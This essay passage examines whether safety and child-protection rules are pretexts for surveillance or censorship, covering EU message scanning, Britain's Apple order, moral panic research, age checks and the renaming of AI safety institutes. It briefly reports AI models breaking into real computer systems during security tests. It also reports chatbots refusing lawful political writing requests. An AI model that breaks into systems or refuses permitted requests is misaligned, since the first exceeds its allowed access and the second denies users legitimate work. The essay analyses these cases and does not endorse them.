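FBI leaders then damaged their own case by repeating an inflated figure. During 2017 and early 2018 they said that encryption had kept them out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI admitted that it had counted many devices more than once and blamed a programming error involving three databases. The overcount could have been an honest mistake, but it is harder to explain why nobody questioned a number that so strongly supported the FBI's argument.

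### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Opponents call it Chat Control and have suspected it of hidden aims, namely enabling general surveillance and creating a market for scanning software.

Some of the evidence for the surveillance charge came from officials. In 2023 Wired published a leaked survey of member states' views. Pixel Envy's *Survey of E.U. Member Countries Indicates Strong Support for Weakening End-to-End Encryption* quotes Spain's representatives as saying that the law should ideally stop European providers from using end-to-end encryption. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network obtained the record of a 2022 meeting at which Europol, the EU's police agency, asked for unfiltered access to the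 data from scanning and suggested extending detection to other crimes.

The same journalists reported in September 2023 on Thorn, an American charity that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded. Thorn sells software that detects abuse images. It had declared spending more than €600,000 on EU lobbying in 2022, and it was in close contact with the department of Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible for the proposal. The Commission at first withheld some of their correspondence to protect Thorn's commercial interests, which did not reassure critics who doubted that the charity was disinterested. Johansson denied that Thorn had any improper influence. Thorn has no shareholders, but it earns money from its software, and a scanning requirement would probably have enlarged its market.

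In the same month, the Commission ran advertisements for the proposal on X in countries whose governments had doubts about it. It targeted them to avoid people interested in subjects such as Brexit or certain right-wing politicians and parties. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, ruled that the Commission had unlawfully processed data about political opinions, and reprimanded it. Johansson's officials had broken the rules on personal data while promoting a proposal for access to private messages, though the ruling is not evidence about whether they cared about children.

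Critics remember these episodes together. In *Chat Control*, Alexandersson (2026) recalls rigged opinion polls, odd lobbying campaigns with Hollywood celebrities, Commission officials who held two roles, and a disinformation campaign by the Commission.

The proposal has since become much narrower. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, recounts that both the Parliament and, after years of negotiation, the member states rejected the scanning of encrypted messages. Suspicion of motives may have contributed, but so did legal and technical objections that would hold even if every official were sincere. The member states' position of November 2025 also dropped the explicit duty to scan, but a critic quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, argued that the new text would put indirect pressure on companies to scan "voluntarily".

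Voluntary scanning is now the main dispute. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others already search unencrypted messages under a temporary law. Talks on renewing it collapsed in April 2026, and several people accused the Parliament of failing to protect children, according to EDRi, an association of digital rights groups. So opponents of scanning also have to defend their motives. The extension went through in July even though members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 against it, which Alexandersson attributes to procedural trickery. The extended law lasts until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

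For the permanent law, the governments want to keep voluntary scanning of all users, while the Parliament wants searches limited to specific suspects and known images, with a judge's approval. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that at least nine countries want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming too. The negotiators had provisionally agreed in June to leave encrypted messages out. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed deleting the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter,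 signed by nearly 600 scientists, against indiscriminate scanning. As of early December there was no agreement, and the next talks were due on 8 December.

The late change is likely to do harm whatever Ireland's reason for it, because people who had said that the governments would try again to get access to encrypted messages can now cite a document as evidence.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts backups in iCloud, the company's online storage service, with keys stored only on the user's devices. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep a way to read those backups. The order, called a technical capability notice, reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain.

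The British government gives the familiar reasons of terrorism, child abuse and organised crime. It adds that a judge can already authorise access to a suspect's home, parcels or car, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep helping as it used to. Opponents suspect that the government wants much broader power over everyone's data. That suspicion was reasonable because the original notice also covered users outside Britain, and protecting the British public doesn't obviously require access to the backups of people in other countries, such as Brazil. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government later narrowed its demand to users in Britain, and that Apple has gone back to court to fight the new version.

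For almost two years ministers would not say whether any notice existed. Apple and several campaigners challenged this refusal in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026), and on 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They found that confirming it would tell Britain's enemies nothing new. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

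Some of the best criticism of the secrecy came from people sympathetic to the government's aims. Jeremy Fleming, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in 2025 that the agencies needed more openness to protect their "license to operate" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Fleming wants the agencies to keep their powers, and he was warning that secrecy could damage their legitimacy.

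The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is due in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that in late November people outside Britain could still turn on the encrypted backups.

### Polls with opposite results

Both sides say that the public agrees with them, and both can cite surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 Americans in February 2016, 51 per cent said that Apple should unlock the San Bernardino phone and 38 per cent said that it should not. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 46 per cent agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the court order and 35 per cent disagreed.

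The gap over message scanning is much wider. The European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) reports a survey of more than 26,000 people in all 27 member states, in which 78 per cent supported the proposed law. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, replied in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control* with a survey in which 72 per cent rejected scanning. In April 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which campaigns for strong encryption, commissioned polls in several countries. SC Magazine UK's *British public rejects government access to encrypted messages* gives the British results, and Alexandersson gives the Swedish ones. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which had no proposal to promote, asked about the subject in November 2025 for *Encryption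 and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026).

The table gives the questions in shortened form, with the original words in quotation marks.

| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, EU | Should services "detect child sexual abuse material and grooming conversations in messages" when a platform carries a significant risk of abuse? | 87% in favour |
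| European Commission, EU | Should they do so in end-to-end encrypted messages, given the same risk? | 83% in favour |
| Survey that Breyer cites, EU | After an account of the high risk of false alarms: do you want services to search your own private messages when nobody suspects you? | 72% against |
| CDT, Britain | Should access to personal messages require a court order? | 89% yes |
| CDT, Sweden | Do the security risks of police access outweigh the benefits, or the reverse? | 40% risks, 34% benefits |
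| FRA, EU | "How important is it to you that your private communication" has the protection of encryption? | 77% very or fairly important |
| Pew, United States | Should Apple unlock the phone to help the FBI, or refuse in order to keep other users' information secure? | 51% unlock, 38% refuse |

The Commission asked about finding criminals, while the survey Breyer cites asked people about their own messages. The Commission's wording also implies that the software detects only abuse, but Breyer says that up to 80 per cent of the messages and photos that machines report are irrelevant to any crime.

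Even an accurate scanning program can produce mostly false alarms, because very few messages contain abuse material. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day and one in a million, or 1,000, contains such material. A program that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in 100,000 innocent messages would produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. Matching known images can be far more reliable, so someone could sensibly support scanning for those but oppose scanning for new images or grooming.

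The Commission's survey had other faults. Before asking whether people supported the law, the Commission told them that without it even voluntary detection would become illegal. It also asked whether exchanges of abuse material "should be left undetected", and 16 per cent agreed, which suggests that some people weren't reading closely. Martin Höpner of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies called such items "sunshine questions", since hardly anyone could give an answer the Commission didn't want. But Breyer overstates the problem when he says that only one question concerned messages, because another was about encrypted messages. The Commission also warned people that detection tools could affect privacy, and 89 per cent still supported tools that look for known images.

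Breyer's preferred question biases people the other way, because it describes the errors but not the children whom scanning might help. Supporters can cite further polls. ECPAT (2023), a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 25,151 adults in Britain and 15 EU countries and reports that 71 per cent were willing to give up some online privacy to help protect children.

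The same person could give most of these answers. Somebody may want the police to find abuse material, want a judge to approve each search and think encryption important. The Swedish question that set risks directly against benefits produced the closest result. I would not be surprised by the same division elsewhere, although in Britain 53 per cent thought the risks were greater. The pollsters did not ask whether officials' stated reasons were their real ones, so the polls can't measure how much the pretext charge has reduced support. The nearest evidence is about trust. Two thirds of the British respondents would not trust the current government or any future one with access to encrypted messages. In the FRA survey, 37 per cent of Europeans worried about the police reading their private communications without permission, and 62 per cent worried about criminals doing so. Worry about the police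 ranged from 11 per cent in Sweden to 58 per cent in Poland.

### The governments' reply

Governments can answer that the crimes are real and very common. According to the Commission's survey, 85 million pictures and videos of child sexual abuse were reported worldwide in 2021, and 70 per cent of the reports from the EU came from messages, email and chat. A paper in the Council of the EU's files describes the police as "going dark", meaning they are losing access to evidence as more services encrypt what people send.

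Officials on both sides of the Atlantic have also made much the same request for more than thirty years, under governments of different parties. If terrorism were only a politician's convenient excuse, one might expect the request to fade when that politician left office. Its persistence suggests that investigators are really frustrated. It doesn't prove that they would use access only for the crimes they mention, because officials who wanted general access would also have kept asking.

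Supporters of access are hardest to answer when they ask what investigators should do instead. The police can hack an individual suspect's phone, as the FBI eventually did in San Bernardino, and the expense discourages them from hacking everyone's. Yet some campaigners against scanning also oppose police hacking. Tomova and Berthélémy (2023), who called the EU draft "de facto spyware", describe it as part of a wider trend that includes police hacking. Someone who rejects both should say how investigators are to find abusers who use encrypted apps, or openly accept that investigators will miss some of them. The Parliament's plan for searches of named suspects is at least an answer, although it does little to find abusers whom nobody suspects yet.

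This reply is a strong argument that the danger is real and a fairly strong one that officials are sincere. It is a weaker argument for the rule, because a successor or a hacker can still get hold of an honest official's means of access.

### Which warning signs carry over to AI

Of the four cues that kept raising suspicion in these disputes, a scope wider than the stated aim is the best evidence of pretext. A poor fit with their stated purpose likewise counted against the oil quotas Stigler studied. An AI law defended as protection against catastrophe would invite the same suspicion if it also governed what chatbots may say about politics. Requiring companies to search users' conversations for questions about weapons would repeat most of the encryption dispute, since the same search could be used to look for other things. A requirement to publish a safety plan creates no comparable means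 of watching people.

Secrecy is weaker evidence, because honest investigators keep secrets too. AI testers have good reason to withhold the details of how a model might help somebody make a weapon, but much less reason to hide that a test took place, who ran it or what powers the government used. The British tribunal rejected this second kind of secrecy.

Overstated figures reduce trust in whoever published them, though the cause may be carelessness. AI rules are vulnerable to this problem because nobody can correct a forecast like Hubinger's the way journalists could eventually correct the FBI's count of locked phones. Counts of actual incidents would be easier to check, and a sponsor who inflated them would probably lose trust later.

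The most common reason for suspecting a pretext is that a vendor would profit, but it is also the least informative, since almost any safety rule creates work for someone. Companies that sell AI testing or monitoring could end up in Thorn's position if they lobby for a duty to buy such services. Apple fought the orders it received, so its customers could see that it and the government were on opposite sides. But when a frontier AI developer asks for rules that will bind it and its competitors, the public sees no such conflict and has to judge from the rules themselves who would gain.

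## Moral panic research and the "panic" label

Opponents of message scanning often say that governments are exploiting a moral panic, a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the harm that set it off. People say the same about many laws meant to protect children from new technology, and some now say it about AI. Calling something a panic differs from calling it a pretext, because someone who panics believes in the danger and overestimates it, while someone who uses a pretext may not care about the danger at all. Both accusations can be true of the same law if one group stirs up alarm that another group feels.

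### How alarm builds up

Over the Easter weekend of 1964, young people scuffled and broke windows in Clacton, an English seaside town, doing about £500 worth of damage. National newspapers described an invasion by two gangs, the Mods and the Rockers. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) used the episode to show how alarm develops. People begin to see some group as a threat to society's values. Newspapers portray the group in stereotypes, politicians and bishops condemn it, and experts offer explanations and remedies. The alarm then fades, though it may leave new laws behind. Cohen called the people at the centre of the alarm "folk devils" and thought the reaction could make their behaviour worse, since newspapers that predict trouble at the next holiday weekend also publicise it.

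In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and his colleagues applied the idea to mugging, an American word that British newspapers had recently adopted for street robbery. In one 1973 case, a judge in Birmingham sentenced a 16-year-old to 20 years' detention. Hall's group argued that police chiefs, judges and editors described the problem in almost identical terms, and that the resulting alarm won public support for tougher policing. A moral panic, they wrote, "lends its legitimacy to a 'more than usual' exercise of control". Their argument concerns what the alarm did for the state and leaves open whether the judges and editors believed what they said, much as Serazio leaves open the motives of AI companies.

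In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five features of a moral panic. People worry about some conduct (concern) and treat those responsible as enemies (hostility). Most people agree about the threat (consensus), they exaggerate it (disproportionality), and the alarm rises and falls suddenly (volatility). Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list omits an essential feature, which is that people treat the conduct as a symptom of wider moral decline. After a series of shootings of London teenagers in 2007, for instance, one British politician went on to complain about binge drinking, premature babies and poor language skills.

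### Who starts it

Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three explanations of where panics come from. The alarm may begin with the public, who attach their anxieties to a new object. An elite may create it deliberately, exaggerating one problem to distract people from another. Or interest groups such as police forces, professional bodies and newspapers may promote an issue that brings them money, readers or standing.

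Only the elite and interest-group explanations imply a pretext, and the interest-group explanation implies it less firmly, because a campaigner can gain from a cause and believe in it too. If a politician is instead responding to frightened voters, he may be acting for the reasons he gives. Some evidence suggests that such fear arises without anyone organising it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people who had grown up with a technology were less inclined to think that it corrupts the young.

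Some people do set out to cause alarm. Garland mentions producers of acid house records who tried to provoke a panic about the drug ecstasy at raves, because outrage was free publicity. Critics make a similar accusation when they say AI companies warn of danger as a form of marketing. But critics usually have less evidence than this, often only that somebody gained from the alarm, as the police did from the alarm over mugging.

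### Panics about technology

In *To Catch a Predator?*, Marwick (2008) coined the word "technopanic" for moral panics about new technology. She compared the alarm over internet pornography in 1996 with the later alarm over sexual predators on MySpace, then a popular social network. She argued that in both cases lawmakers used harm to children to justify restricting what people could see online.

Technology Liberation Front's *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008) recalls that, in the pornography case, Time magazine publicised a study claiming that 83.5 per cent of online images were pornographic. Scholars quickly discredited it, but Congress still passed the Communications Decency Act, and the Supreme Court struck down the Act's ban on "indecent" material in 1997. The MySpace alarm led to the Deleting Online Predators Act, a bill to make schools and libraries that received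 federal money block social networks. It passed the House of Representatives by 410 votes to 15 in 2006 and then died in the Senate. The danger it addressed was real but differed from the popular picture, since researchers at the University of New Hampshire found that most offenders who met their victims online had not hidden that they were adults looking for sex.

Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, developed the idea of technopanics in a 2013 law review article. He blamed them partly on nostalgia and the news value of frightening stories, which belong to the public explanation, and partly on special interests. Companies that sell security products, for example, gain when customers are afraid. Thierer preferred education and gradual adaptation to preventive bans. He has opposed technology regulation for much of his career, which is a reason to discount his use of the word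 somewhat, as he would discount a security company's warnings.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) is a psychologist's account of why the same argument keeps returning. Orben compares researchers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill forever.

The cycle begins when a device spreads quickly and people assume it affects everyone powerfully and in the same way. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many, she wrote, consumed these "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink".

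Politicians then take up the alarm and leave scientists to find the answer. In 1954 senators investigated whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, as the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham maintained. Orben thinks the publicity helped Senator Estes Kefauver's presidential ambitions, although he was already famous for his hearings on organised crime. Carol Tilley later examined Wertham's papers and found that he had altered some of his evidence. Long before that, the alarm had led publishers to adopt a code that kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles. William Gaines, who published the best-known horror comics, believed that his competitors had aimed the code at him. If he was right, incumbents used an alarm that they did not start.

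In the next stage, scientists start over instead of building on research into earlier technologies. American studies of the cinema published in 1933 had already considered how a film's effects might depend on a child's age, sex and experience. Researchers who studied later media tended to begin by asking whether the whole technology harmed all children, and only afterwards returned to these differences.

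Finally, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and a newer technology becomes the main worry. As late as 1989, an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged doctors not to play down television's influence just because statistical proof was missing. Attention then moved to video games and later to social media.

This history is weaker evidence against the next alarm than it looks. People remember the fear of radio addiction as a panic because so little came of it. They rarely mention early warnings about leaded petrol or cigarettes alongside it, because those warnings were correct. Estimating how often alarm about a new product is excessive would require counting both kinds. Orben expects that somebody will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she accepts the philosopher David Collingridge's point that by the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology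 too much to change it easily. She recommends acting early on incomplete evidence, then monitoring the results and correcting the policy.

### Out of proportion to what?

A critic who calls a reaction disproportionate needs some measure of the true harm. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington made this objection to Hall's work in 1986. Hall's group had argued that robbery was growing no faster than in earlier years. But if robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and then to 1,400, the growth rate falls from 20 per cent to about 17 even though the number of victims goes up by 200 each time. Waddington also objected that Hall's group had not explained what a proportionate response would have been.

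Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replied to later critics who said both that nobody can measure proportion and that the alarm over LSD in the 1960s was proportionate. These claims contradict each other, and he thinks the alarm was a clear case of panic. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey commission on drugs called LSD a greater threat than the Vietnam War. The following year the journal *Science* published a poor study suggesting that the drug damaged chromosomes, and a careful refutation in 1971 received much less attention.

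Goode suggests looking for practical clues to a panic: false horror stories circulate, people present the rarest outcomes as typical, nobody checks the claims, and politicians propose suspending ordinary constitutional protections. These clues are easier to establish than the overall size of a danger, but they can also appear when the danger is serious. For example, the FBI's count of locked phones was badly wrong, but the murders in San Bernardino had still happened.

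Cohen warned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the problem is imaginary. He distinguished two meanings of "exaggerated". People may overstate a problem compared with the best available evidence, or they may give it too much attention compared with more serious problems. He also described the complaint that liberals and leftists use the label because they refuse to take ordinary people's anxieties seriously.

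Garland finds some truth in that complaint, since sociologists rarely apply the term to worries they share. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and ended up trying to raise public concern. Jock Young, one of the first sociologists to write about moral panics, later helped found a school of criminology whose motto was to take crime seriously. Garland therefore pairs panic with denial, an underreaction to something terrible that critics who are always looking for panic will tend to miss.

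### What would make alarm about AI a panic

Some writers already place concern about AI in this tradition. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, points out that portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all went through "privacy panic cycles" before people got used to them, and suggests that some current worries about AI may fade in the same way. This claim is modest and plausible for privacy, but it is less helpful for catastrophic risk, because getting used to a machine doesn't make it less able to cause a disaster.

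Cohen's first comparison requires evidence about the danger itself. In 2026 developers and government testers documented incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests, so the behaviour is real. Judging how much alarm it deserves also requires knowing how many test runs produced those incidents, how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, how well safeguards catch it, and whether it becomes more dangerous as the models improve. These are ordinary empirical questions, and better reporting would make them easier to answer. Reporting a break-in during a test as typical chatbot behaviour would match one of Goode's clues.

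The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement depends on it. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 will think the rule costs a hundred times what it is worth, and will see a panic. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is roughly 1 per cent a year, at which the rule would be worth at least ten times what it costs. Counting incidents can't settle which estimate is right, so anyone who confidently calls the concern a panic needs an argument, beyond examples of past panics, that the probability is low.

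The other comparison, which underlies the distraction charge, has more serious problems. It requires evidence that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms such as copyright theft.

Alarm about AI catastrophe also does not fit the theory well. Garland notes that some sociologists separate moral panics from fears about material hazards such as nuclear accidents, although he thinks they can draw the line too sharply. There is no consensus about AI of the kind Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe. Cohen thought a successful panic needs a "soft target, easily denounced, with little power", which does not describe a large AI company well. Alarm about what chatbots do to children fits better, because it has sympathetic victims and raises questions about how the young should live.

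### Age checks and the Kids Online Safety Act

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites with pornography and some other harmful material to check that their users are adults. Supporters want to keep children away from such material. Opponents object to handing over identity documents, and many of them call the law censorship. Reform UK promised to repeal it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, responded that the party's leader, Nigel Farage, was on the side of predators.

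Opponents of the law soon had an example of excessive blocking. YouGov's *How have Britons reacted to age verification* cites a Financial Times report that users could not see a post on X about one of YouGov's own polls because its title contained the word "pornography". This is evidence of the law's effects, but only weak evidence of what ministers wanted.

YouGov polled the public just before the age checks began, six days afterwards, and about eight months later. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* reports a survey of 2,196 people in early August 2025.

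| Survey | Support age checks | Expect them to work |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, just before the checks began | 80% | 34% |
| YouGov, 31 July 2025 | 69% | 24% |
| Ipsos, 1–5 August 2025 | 69% | 27% |
| YouGov, about eight months after the checks began | 75% | 28% or 31% |

YouGov's latest article gives both figures for expected effectiveness. Support appeared to fall during the first week, but this is uncertain because the earlier question mentioned only pornography websites, while the later one covered any site that might contain pornographic material. Ipsos asked about the broader aim of keeping illegal and harmful material away from under-18s.

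Support for the law is high in every survey, but confidence that it will work is low. In the latest poll, YouGov found that 54 per cent of supporters, or about 40 per cent of all Britons, expected the checks to be ineffective. These supporters may think that a weak barrier is better than none, or want the law to express disapproval. Many also face little inconvenience from the checks. Only 34 per cent of Britons had come across them, compared with 67 per cent of men in Generation Z, who were almost evenly divided (46 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against). Still, 63 per cent of all those who had encountered the checks supported them.

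Expecting censorship did not always turn people against the law either. Ipsos found that 58 per cent thought the Act would lead to government censorship of online content. If 69 per cent support the checks and 58 per cent expect censorship, at least 27 per cent of the public must do both, which is at least 39 per cent of the checks' supporters. Most Reform UK voters (56 per cent) also supported the checks, despite their party's promise to repeal the law.

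The pollsters asked what the Act would do, not why the government wanted it, so these answers don't measure suspicion of the government's motives. Someone can expect a well-meant law to end in censorship. YouGov asked its question with and without the explanation that the checks were "to prevent under-18s from accessing those websites", and the results were almost identical. There is therefore no sign that stating this purpose won people over or put them off, perhaps because they had already assumed it.

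Willingness to comply was much lower than support. Only 48 per cent told Ipsos they would be likely to prove their age to use a website, and 14 per cent said so for a pornography site. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), a survey of more than 3,700 people, found that 45 per cent of pornography users had visited sites without the required checks. The foundation works to prevent child sexual abuse and supports the law, so it had little reason to exaggerate the law's failures. Distrust may weaken the law most by leading people to avoid the checks, although embarrassment and worries about stolen data would also lead people to avoid them.

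Support also depends on who has to prove their age. Britain is preparing to ban under-16s from social media, and Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026) reports that 69 per cent would support such a law. Support fell to 50 per cent when the question added that everyone in the country would have to verify their identity.

The American dispute has produced more direct evidence about motive. The Kids Online Safety Act, first introduced in 2022, would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid lawsuits.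 Some opponents also suspected that conservative officials would use the bill against material about gay and transgender people.

Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two main sponsors, strengthened that suspicion. In a 2023 video, she listed protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" among conservative priorities, then discussed the bill. Her office said these were separate subjects. Richard Blumenthal, the other main sponsor, is a Democrat with no such priority, so the bill, like the FBI's case against Apple, had no single motive.

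In February 2024 the sponsors changed the text so that state attorneys general, who are mostly elected politicians, could no longer enforce the duty of care. Several large LGBT organisations then dropped their opposition. The officials they were most worried about had lost the power to enforce the duty, so the groups did not have to decide what Blackburn had meant. The civil-liberties groups continued to oppose the bill because platforms would still have a reason to delete too much.

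## Safety and security as suspected cover for censorship or political control

American conservatives have been the most worried that AI safety will be used to suppress lawful speech, whereas most of those who feared this from the Kids Online Safety Act were civil libertarians and liberals. The conservatives' suspicion began with social media, where the staff who remove posts usually work in a department called "trust and safety". During 2020 and 2021 the platforms took down many posts about COVID-19 and the presidential election, sometimes after federal officials had asked them to. Two Republican-led states and several users sued over those requests. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that they had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. By then many Republicans took "safety" to mean removing their opinions.

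### How "AI safety" came to sound like censorship

The Biden administration's AI policy made it easy to extend this suspicion to AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and told agencies to prevent AI from discriminating in areas such as housing. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published a list of twelve risks from generative AI. The list included help with chemical and biological weapons as well as hateful content, harmful bias and threats to "information integrity", which include misinformation. NIST also housed the new US AI Safety Institute. That month the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, complaining that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

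Google made the complaint more believable in February 2024, when its Gemini model changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's Founding Fathers in pictures that users requested. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for cases where that made no sense. It soon stopped Gemini from drawing people. The pictures showed that a company could build a social preference into a model without telling its users. They aren't evidence of government censorship, because no official had asked for them.

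Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that he would talk about AI opportunity instead, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also raised regulatory capture, warning that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes that passage with approval. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's statement.

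Vance said, however, that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He distinguished between protecting a child from an online predator and stopping adults from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He said that day that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites the Gemini pictures without naming Google. The order covers only government purchases and allows exceptions for national security systems.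 A company can satisfy part of it by disclosing the instructions it gives its model.

The order can also be accused of censorship. Its stated aim is accuracy, but the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which Trump listed concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A rule meant only to ensure accuracy would not need to single out one side's ideas. The best defence of the order is that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys, and a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the order.

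### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its institute first. Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the institute will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious dangers such as AI help with chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he reconciled the two claims by telling Parliament that the new name better reflects what the team had always concentrated on, and that other parts of his department deal with bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

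This was mostly true. The institute had done some work on bias, including a test, described in February 2024, of the career advice language models give different kinds of people. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as one of those experts. But testing for dangerous capabilities continued, and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse. Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend.

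Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, gave a more accusatory reason on 3 June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. He gave no example of such censorship. The institute had no power to impose standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed voluntarily in 2024 to let it test their models.

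Lutnick kept much of the old work on CAISI's list of duties. Its staff would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He put more weight on assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and asked CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, treats the core mission as unchanged under the new name. Carvao (2025) sees a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Lutnick's list supports MacKenzie's view insofar as the testing continues, but the purpose officials now give for it fits Carvao's account.

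The American institute's work also still included political content. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its staff measured how easily the models could be made to obey malicious requests and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Measuring a model's politics doesn't censor anybody, but the old institute could have made the same defence.

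### Where the charge is right, and where it is not

Some safety policies did restrict lawful speech. In 2024 Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave leading chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of them. Some would not write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sport, though most would write one in favour. Legislators have also tried to restrict speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it would also have restricted satire.

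Testing a model for dangerous capabilities doesn't require removing anyone's opinions, and the results don't depend on the tester's politics. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers might ask it to plan the steps or correct a failed experiment, and have biologists grade the answers. To find out whether it can hack, they give it a practice network and see how far it gets.

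This reply is weaker on what companies do with the results. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, the model may also refuse to tell a student something that is in their textbook. That restricts lawful information, though not political opinion. Officials who can delay a model's release after a bad result also gain influence over the company, which they could use for other purposes.

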